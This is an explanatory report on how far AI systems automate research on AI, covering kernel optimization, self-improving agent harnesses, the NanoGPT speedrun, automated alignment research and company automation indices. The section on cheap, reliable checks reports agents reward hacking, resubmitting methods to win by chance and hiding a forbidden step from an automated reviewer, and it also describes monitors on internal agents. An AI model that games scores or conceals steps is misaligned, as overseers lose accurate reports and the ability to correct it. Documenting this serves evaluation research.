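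Saving 1% on a training run that occupies thousands of chips is worth a lot of money, but it's small compared with the normal pace of progress. Genewein and colleagues put the long-run improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about 3 times a year, which works out to roughly 1% every three days. The comparison is rough because a faster kernel does the same calculation in less time, while a better algorithm may need less calculation. Still, it would take many such gains to change the overall pace. AlphaEvolve may help more by making them easier to find. Google DeepMind reports that it cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

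The same announcement listed other results:

- A scheduling rule for Google's data centres recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. It had been in production for more than a year.
- A change to an arithmetic circuit removed unnecessary bits. Google's chip designers checked it and accepted it for a coming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the company's own AI chip.
- A version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, ran up to 32.5% faster.

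Unlike the Gemini kernel, the FlashAttention result came without a figure for the time saved in training a whole model.

A year later, the circuit had been built into the chip. Google DeepMind (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing TPUs, and says it found better cache policies, the rules for which data a chip keeps in fast memory, in two days instead of months. Chip improvements take time to reach a successor, because Google has to manufacture and install the chips before it can train anything on them. When Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, it still cited the original 23% and 1% figures for Gemini training.

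OpenAI has since reported larger savings in serving models to users. According to its *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), GPT‑5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses in production, and OpenAI's kernel work as a whole cut the cost of serving by 20%. At that saving, the same budget serves 1.25 times as much. OpenAI had trained the model specifically to write kernels in two programming languages that the company maintains, and it invested in tools to check that the new kernels calculate correctly.

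GPT‑5.6 Sol also worked on its own draft model, a much smaller network that predicts the next several tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass. The more predictions are right, the fewer slow passes the main model needs. GPT‑5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It then started the training and monitored it, stepping in when hardware failed or training became unstable. OpenAI says the resulting improvements made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

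That work covers much of the process of making a model, from trial runs to supervised training, and the result went into use. But the draft model only supports the main model by predicting what it would write. Its accuracy is easy to measure, and nobody had to decide what it should value or which abilities to give up for others. Faster generation could also shorten a successor's reinforcement learning, though OpenAI reports the gains only for serving.

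### A repeated test of training code

Production results are hard to compare over time, because each model starts from code that earlier models and people have already improved. To avoid this problem, Anthropic gives every new Claude the same exercise. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

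In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the original code run about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

These multiples don't measure how much faster Anthropic trains its models. The company warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much the original code can be improved, which explains much of the contrast with AlphaEvolve. A kernel that experts have tuned for years might yield a 23% speedup, while a neglected program could yield far more. The human reference is also limited because it gives the time a person needs to reach a fourfold speedup, not the best a person could do in a week. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the test.

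The comparison between models is more informative. Since the exercise stays the same, the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that later models are better at one job involved in making models, and showing recursive gain requires this kind of evidence. How much the improvement matters depends on how much room for improvement remains in the real training code and on how much of the whole process this job represents.

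OpenAI has a similar set of internal tests, in which its newer model also beats its predecessor at work that helps to build models. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July launch announcement, reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol scores 61.1% on writing kernels, against 29.3% for GPT‑5.5, and 68.3% on debugging research systems, against 50%. Even so, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* puts the whole GPT‑5.6 family below OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

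### The computing power that coding agents use

Companies' reliance on AI for engineering also shows in how much computing power they devote to it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run models that write code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Internal use of agents, measured in tokens, had grown about 22-fold. OpenAI cautioned that such figures do not measure research progress on their own.

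A share can't exceed 100%, so one that grows 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI didn't publish the share itself, which could have gone from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. It also didn't explain why the share grew so much faster than the number of tokens. One possible reason is that larger models use more compute for each token, and another is that the two counts may cover different groups of staff.

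Later figures from OpenAI show that by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June agents had run for less total time than people worked. These figures measure only how long agents ran, so they include time spent on dead ends.

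The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that spending rose most steeply in late July and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT‑6 Astra. If so, people may have delegated more because the new model could do more, or because it was new. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the results. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* pointed out, about an earlier set of adoption figures, that OpenAI both sells Codex and measures its success.

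Coding agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments, but researchers don't seem to be running fewer experiments so far. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's total compute had also grown significantly.

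## How well do AI systems do research on AI?

AI systems do well at research when the task is to improve a measure someone has already chosen, such as the time needed to train a small model. They do much worse when they have to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it, and notice that a result is wrong. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that most tests of automated AI research cover only the first kind of work, optimization, because a program can score it. The published evidence therefore mostly covers the work that agents do best.

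### Searching for a better score

The simplest kind of automated research repeatedly edits one program. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026), as Kirgis and colleagues summarize it, edits the training code of a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. In a short loop, an agent changes the code, a program measures the resulting training loss or efficiency, and the loop keeps the change if the measurement improves. The loop can run a great many trials, but it improves only the small model's training code, not the agent that edits it. A long list of accepted edits is therefore no evidence of recursive gain, and neither are AlphaEvolve's faster kernels.

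In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents edit their own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a system that may rewrite itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its agents instead. It builds a branching archive of agents and keeps them according to their scores on SWE-bench and Polyglot, two sets of programming problems. The assumption is that an agent that programs better will also be better at reprogramming itself. This is plausible, but Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, note that the programming score is only a proxy for that ability. Parts of the search procedure also never change. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which describes a similar system, says that gains in coding ability will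 "hopefully" compound.

Srikanth's team works at Weco AI, a company with its own research agent in production, and tried to get rid of the proxy. Their system, AIDE², grades agents directly on AI research tasks, such as training a model to meet a target or improving another agent's prompts. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. It tries out changes until the money runs out, then hands in one solution. A program scores that solution on data that the agent never saw, and the agent's grade is the average over all the tasks:

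grade = (hidden score on task 1 + … + hidden score on task T) / T

In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, and rewrites the best one. If the rewrite gets a higher grade, it replaces the original. Every version has the same budget and the underlying models stay the same (Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer one), so all the improvement has to come from the harness.

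In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which raised the best grade, from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. One of these, a weather-forecasting program, was quite unlike the selection tasks. However, the version accepted at step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks. Two more complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

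The useful rewrites were changes a good engineer might try. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final one switches among five broad strategies and regularly tries a new one on the leading solution. It also replaces the full history of the search with a short summary, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more money for trials. Some additions had no effect, such as a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution with one lucky score, which never changed a choice.

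Another rewrite patched a faulty scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the test when it could have exploited it. But a patch like this can raise the agent's score without making it better at research, which is a reason to give more weight to the outside benchmarks.

Weco's human-built agent wrote all 99 rewrites in AIDE², so the improved versions never did any of the improving. Srikanth's team tested separately whether they could, by putting the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and comparing it with the human-built agent in the same role. Studies of self-improvement usually lack this kind of swap test. Each agent was given the same research agent to improve, in three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 with the step-47 version in charge and 0.782 with the human-built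 agent. The step-47 version got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, against 40 for the other, but the runs varied so much that the team calls the result inconclusive. More runs would have cost too much. The test also left out the simple agent that the process began with, so nobody knows whether the step-47 version is better at improving agents than that one.

### What agents find for the money

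Giving agents a fixed budget makes it possible to compare them with one another, but not to judge whether a company should hire people instead. METR (2026) addressed that question with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. According to METR (2026), AI agents had set four recent records by April 2026. The contest is tiny compared with frontier training, but its results can spread. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights that came out of the speedrun, is now widely used.

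METR measures an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only when the budget is below this level. To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% speedup. After comparing this with other estimates, METR settled on 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This figure excludes the contributors' modest computing costs and the published research they drew on.

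The agents started from a March 2026 record in which training took about 86 seconds. Each of six models could spend up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 chips for experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs.

Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon came out at $3,300. At the human rate, that sum buys 3,300 / 2,500 ≈ 1.3%, which is what the agent had found by the time it had spent as much. The full $10,000 would buy about 4% from people, well over twice what the agent managed. The horizon depends heavily on the assumed price of human work:

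| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the agents' costs, and METR thinks its setup wasted many of those experiments. But it doubts that the agents would have found much larger speedups with a cheaper setup.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best agents' ideas, but those ideas accounted for only 50 to 60% of the speedup. He called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", meaning that the agents adjusted numerical settings, which help other models less than design changes would. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants. It also had the idea the maintainer liked best, a faster way to feed data to the chips, which it found by studying the timings in its own training logs. METR concludes that agents working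 alone have had very little effect on progress in the speedrun. People working with agents might do better, but the study didn't test this.

A faster NanoGPT doesn't make Opus 4.8 more capable, so the experiment isn't a self-improvement loop, but it does compare successive models on the same task. Two newer models found real gains in code that people had been refining for two years, while two older models found none that held up. This complements Anthropic's test on less polished code, in which the speedup grew from 3x to 52x. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains its models on the speedrun, and METR found signs of such contamination in separate runs that started from a much older record.

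### Agents that design their own experiments

In some projects, people choose the problem and how to score it, then let AI agents work out the rest. Anthropic published one such project in April 2026, on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers recovered 23% of that gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. Their solution didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

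The larger follow-up is Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. It covers ten unwanted behaviours, among them deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote a description of a new training method, and trained a small open model with it for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks. On each one, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

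share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has a share of one half. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method couldn't succeed without improving the model on every benchmark. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

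For all ten behaviours, the leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In an early trial closer to building a successor, Claude Sonnet 5 did the same kind of work on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version came close to the released model's scores on these ten behaviours, which cover only part of alignment.

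For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose ideas for seven of the behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also found that agents did no better when they started from a human idea, and suggest that current agents may not need such guidance. People had already given the agents a good deal of guidance, though, by choosing the behaviours and validating the benchmarks.

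### Choosing a question and judging the evidence

Most research decisions have no benchmark. Anthropic tried to measure how well Claude makes them by using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher's choice had sent the session off course for a while. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

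The judge preferred the proposal of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in about 66 of the 129 cases (51%). It preferred that of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, in about 83 (64%). This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's staff, because the researcher had gone wrong in all these cases. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move had been a strong one, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more meaningful, because they all faced the same cases. Even so, nobody carried out the proposed steps, and the judge belongs to the same family as the models it was judging.

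A stricter test is having an AI system produce a complete piece of research. The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, takes research from the first idea to the written paper. In 2025, three manuscripts by its second version went through blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's makers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

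Kirgis and colleagues doubt that acceptances like this prove much. Generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and publicize the ones that get in. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

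Their alternative is the shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions from two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' work. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was fitted to. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credit for chips.

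The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and produced two finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the researchers who ran the study rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

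The agents went wrong after forming their initial hypotheses, which both authors found reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. This fits with research that Srikanth and colleagues cite, in which ideas from language models seemed more novel than those of human experts, but the advantage shrank once somebody carried them out. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, after small tests on artificial data. Although it had 110 hours left, it never went back to look for a better approach, and instead wrote a paper arguing that the signals it was looking for don't exist. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

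Criticism from AI reviewers didn't help the agents much. The reviewer built into their setup rejected every draft, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the money for model use unspent. They also lost track of instructions, so both papers ran over the page limit. However, Kirgis's team found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the data went against them.

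Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, though, since the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. The choice of model doesn't seem to explain them either. When the team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, that agent found a real dataset but otherwise failed in much the same way. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before settling on an idea worth testing properly. Kirgis's team plans to repeat the work with newer models, including Opus 5.

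Other automated research projects have run into related problems. Trehan and Chopra (2026) list failures ranging from implementation drift, in which the code moves away from the intended method, to declaring success too early. Kirgis's agents tended to declare failure too early. An agent that makes either mistake about its results misjudges how much its evidence can support, and more computing power won't correct that if the agent has already stopped investigating.

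### Why cheap, reliable checks matter

Whether results can be checked easily and reliably seems to predict an agent's success better than how specialized the subject is. The agents from AIDE² improved a weather model, even though their selection tasks had never included one, because every attempt received a reliable score. Agents make many attempts, and most are poor, so their usefulness depends on finding the few good ones. This is practical when a check takes two minutes, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, but not when each check takes an expert several days. For some changes to pretraining, a developer may not know whether they help until it has spent millions of dollars on a full-size run.

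The check must also be accurate, because a long search is likely to turn up lucky scores. If an agent tries 150 changes that have no real effect, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best change will typically look about 2.6 points better than the original. Averaging eight runs of every change divides the error by √8 and shrinks the false gain to about 0.9 points, but requires eight times as many runs. METR told its agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs, yet the gains that two of the six models ended up with were still only noise.

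More runs don't help if a higher score doesn't reflect a real improvement. Srikanth's team had agents speed up kernels, scored each kernel on its own, and then put it into a real training program to see how much of the speedup remained. In 21 of the 38 combinations of kernel and program (55%), the original agent had raised its score without a matching real benefit, which researchers call reward hacking. The final agent did so in 12 and Weco's production agent in 15. The decline is encouraging, since nobody had selected for it, but even the best agent's scores were misleading in about a third of the cases. In the speedrun, some of the agents' gains came from stopping the training as soon as the model first reached the target, which the maintainer rejected as brittle.

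Agents sometimes game the score more deliberately. In the alignment study by Chen and colleagues, monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the team excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

A fixed test can also stop distinguishing better versions of an agent from worse ones. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that a self-improving agent slows or stalls once it has learned everything its test can measure, because all later versions get the same score. Researchers who rely on that test alone may miss the problem. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) complain that researchers usually report results for methods of this type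 only on the one benchmark where they help. When Chen's team optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Hidden data and several measures make a false gain less likely, but people have to build them for each new problem.

For open-ended research, the obvious substitute is an AI reviewer. If one could judge research reliably, developers could train models to do better research by using its verdicts as scores in reinforcement learning. The reviewer in Kirgis's study correctly rejected both papers, but it had no good paper to judge, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. It was also milder than the human experts, and one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Yang, the researcher quoted in Der Spiegel, warns that the self-improvement loop may stop after its first round if an AI can't tell whether what it has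 developed is good.

How much this holds back weak RSI depends on how much of the work on a frontier model is optimization. Anthropic argues that nearly all of it is close to optimization, because ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. METR expects at least some frontier research to be cheap to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and small trial runs can replace some of the expensive tests. Cunningham and colleagues say AI might get rapidly better at optimization but not at every type of algorithmic improvement, and the other types would then become the bottleneck. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

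## How much of the work inside AI companies does AI lead?

Benchmarks and experiments test what agents can do, but a company may use agents for much more or much less in its ordinary work. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of what agents do for their own researchers. Anthropic expressed its main measurement as a single percentage, and OpenAI announced that it had reached a milestone it had set a year earlier. Neither result estimates how much of the progress in models comes from AI.

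### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

By Anthropic's count, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development (R&D) in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, lists the monthly figures from March to August as 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26%. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August, but it was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

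To calculate how much of its model development AI leads, Anthropic first collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of which are the most specific kinds of task, such as designing an experiment or fixing a broken training run. Claude then investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model rated each task on a scale of automation levels (ALs).

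The scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 to AL5. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it, AI at AL3 does large portions of a task under close human direction, while at AL4 it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt and a person supervises. Suppose a new model has become worse at arithmetic since a change to its training data, and somebody has to find the cause and repair it. The levels might look like this:

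| Level | The invented task at that level |
|---|---|
| AL0 (no AI) | An engineer reads the logs, compares the old and new data, finds the cause and rewrites the faulty code. |
| AL1 and AL2 (limited help) | Claude suggests possible causes or writes a short script for a chart. The engineer does the rest. |
| AL3 (AI collaborates) | The engineer tells Claude to compare the two datasets, reads the result, asks for a small trial run without one of the sources, and then asks for a specific repair. |
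| AL4 (AI leads) | The engineer writes, "Arithmetic scores fell after the data update. Find out why and fix it." Claude runs the comparisons and trials, discovers that a filter has been deleting tables of sums, and repairs it. The engineer checks and approves the repair. |
| AL5 (fully autonomous) | Claude notices the lower scores, decides that they matter, repairs the filter and puts the new data into use. Nobody else is involved. |

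Claude may run the same comparisons and write the same repair at AL3 and AL4, but the engineer chooses the steps at AL3, while Claude chooses them at AL4. The index therefore partly measures how people work. If engineers learned to trust Claude with broader requests, the share of work it leads would rise even if the model stayed the same.

Claude can work at AL5 only if it is allowed to act alone as well as able to. Anthropic could keep the AL5 share at zero indefinitely by requiring a person to approve every change, so the zero is only weak evidence about what Claude could do alone. For the same reason, the index could reach 100% at AL4 while the company still practised weak RSI, as long as people set the goals and could reject the results.

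People supervise work at AL4 without watching every step. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of the most serious to people. Engineers also look at their own agents' results, but the index doesn't measure how carefully.

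### What the 26% depends on

A share of work depends on how much each kind of work counts. In general form,

share led by AI = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where w is the weight of one kind of task, the weights add up to 1, and x is 1 if AI leads that kind of task and 0 if it doesn't. With equal weights, 26% would correspond to about 98 of Anthropic's 378 kinds of task. But suppose AI leads only the repair of crashed jobs, which accounts for half of a team's tasks, a fifth of its hours and a twentieth of the improvement in the next model. Claude would lead 50%, 20% or 5% of the work, depending on the choice of weights. Anthropic has good records of tasks but no comparable way to trace an improvement in a model back to the tasks that produced it.

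The records may also miss important work that leaves no messages or code to sample, such as two researchers deciding over lunch to drop a bad idea. The list of tasks comes from July 2026, so it describes the work Anthropic was doing by then, including any work that agents had made worthwhile.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considers the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. When AI does cleanup that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, that can raise its share of the work, just as it raises its share of the code. The objection is weaker for Anthropic's trend, which is based on a fixed list of tasks, because the list limits how much a changing mix of work can raise the share. The objection still applies to the size of the share, and to any comparison with a company that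 has a different mix of work.

A separate problem is that Claude is rating how much Claude does. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. According to Globaia, they agreed exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time, while two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. It is reassuring that Claude's ratings match staff ratings at least as well as staff ratings match each other. But nearly all the work is at AL3 or AL4, so even a judge that answered "AL3" to everything would be within one level of almost every staff rating.

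The 26% figure depends entirely on the boundary between AL3 and AL4, so an error of one level there matters a great deal. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and 26% was at AL4, so more than 64% was at AL3. If the judge rated a tenth of the AL3 work one level too high and a tenth of the AL4 work one level too low, a true AL4 share of about 21% would appear as 26%, because there is much more AL3 work to misjudge. Errors of this size could not produce a rise from 1% to 26% if the judge was equally strict throughout, so the trend is better supported than the exact figure.

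The boundary between AL3 and AL4 also makes the trend uneven. Gradual improvement within AL3 doesn't change the share until a kind of task moves into AL4, and several kinds can move at about the same time. The share rose by nine percentage points from April to May but by only two the following month. The remaining tasks are probably harder to hand over than the first ones, so there is little reason to extrapolate the trend to 100%.

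Some press accounts made the figures more confusing. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. The 90% already includes the work Claude leads, so the two percentages can't be added together.

Epoch AI has applied the same scale to frontier developers generally. It divided the work of their researchers and engineers into 62 tasks and rated how much of each AI typically handles. It judged that AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching runs, but that no task has reached AL5. Epoch calls these ratings best guesses meant to start a discussion, so they don't independently confirm Anthropic's percentage. They do suggest that the tasks AI leads are mostly in building and running experiments.

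### OpenAI's automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September it said it had reached the goal, "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines the intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, how well defined a task has to be, or how much direction the system may receive. OpenAI could have met it with a system that needs help several times a day (AL3 in Anthropic's terms) or with one that needs a single instruction (AL4), and the two would have very different effects on a research team.

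OpenAI's data on task success provide some evidence on this. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents from January to July, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The definition of the intern extends to tasks that take a few days, and OpenAI notes that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

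The finding covers only tasks that succeeded, so it does not mean that agents complete nearly half of all such tasks alone. If agents succeed at 70 out of 100 tasks and people step in during 40 of those, the agents complete 30 of the 100 without help. An intervention could be anything from answering a simple question to replacing the agent's whole approach. OpenAI doesn't distinguish between these kinds of intervention, so it is difficult to say how much of the researcher's time the agent saved.

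OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is sensible when measuring success, but it probably removes many of the open-ended tasks that are hardest for agents. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, the agents delivered finished papers that specialists rejected. From the session alone, a classifier might have labelled such a task successful or uncertain.

OpenAI classified the tokens that agents produced by phase of work to find out what researchers delegate. The phases were deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August all categories had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share. Tokens are a poor measure of influence, because an agent may need 50,000 tokens to write a program and only 20 to recommend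 cancelling the experiment it was written for. The small share therefore shows that agents write few plans, but not how much weight researchers give to the agents' advice.

Agent runtime is even easier to misread. OpenAI counts 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, but AI doesn't necessarily do 76% of the research (3.1 of 4.1 total workdays), because agent time includes dead ends. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's "researchers" also include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its counts miss some agent use because the tools change quickly.

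The phases OpenAI used and the automation levels Anthropic used come from the same Epoch AI project. OpenAI classified what kind of work its agents do, while Anthropic rated how much of the work AI does, so these figures don't show which company has automated more. The results would be much easier to compare if OpenAI also applied the levels to its own tasks and an outside judge rated both companies.

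### Scores on tests of AI research

The names of OpenAI's internal RSI Index and the public Vals RSI Index suggest a stronger claim than these workplace measures do, but both are scores on a set of tasks. Adding harder tasks or removing easy ones would change a model's score, even if the model and its usefulness to a developer stayed the same. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that a model is 60% of the way to recursive self-improvement.

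Making a successor also requires many steps to go right together. Suppose a project has ten steps that each depend on the one before, and a model gets any one of them right 60% of the time. If it works alone and nobody corrects its mistakes, it completes the project

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6% of the time. If a researcher catches each failure and lets the model try again, the same model might finish most projects and save a lot of work. Its score is the same in both cases, so the score can't show how far the company has automated its research.

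*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists further reasons why benchmark results don't translate directly into automation. Real research has vaguer aims than benchmark tasks, takes longer and involves coordination between projects. Test questions can leak into the training data, and the software around a model can change its score. Most benchmarks test agents alone, although companies mostly use them alongside people. Chan and colleagues think scores can show that AI is getting closer to automating research, but not how far it still has to go.

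AI can also saturate a benchmark long before it masters the related job. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic reports that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Reproducing results is a useful research skill, but the researchers who wrote the paper had already chosen the question, designed the experiments and produced working code. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring that requires evidence from inside AI companies.

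### What outsiders can check

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that could provide such evidence. Five come from experiments, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily operations and four from data about the organization, such as its headcount. They recommend using several together because none tracks automation perfectly. Their proposals also cover what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Anthropic's index doesn't measure this gap, since Claude can lead a task whether the engineer checks the result thoroughly or approves it without checking.

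One of the simpler metrics is the capital share, which is spending on compute as a percentage of all spending on AI R&D. A company that replaces labour with AI should spend relatively more on compute. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else, for a capital share of 80%. If agents allow it to halve the other costs, the share rises to 8/9, or about 89%. But if it doubles its compute spending to train a larger model and hires nobody, the share is 16/18, which is also about 89%. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider would need the number of researchers or a breakdown of how the company uses its compute. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organizations start by estimating both from public sources.

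Other metrics would fill gaps in Anthropic's index more directly. Software that records how researchers divide their time could show whether AI-led work frees them for other research or creates more checking. A list of actions that agents may take without approval would help explain why no work has reached AL5. The company could also count the defects in past code and analyses that AI produced, separating work that people checked closely from work they barely looked at. This count would show how much human review still contributes, but Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies.

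Surveys are much easier to run, but their results are much less trustworthy. METR (2026) reviewed the case about automated R&D in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. People also find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR added that the argument had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

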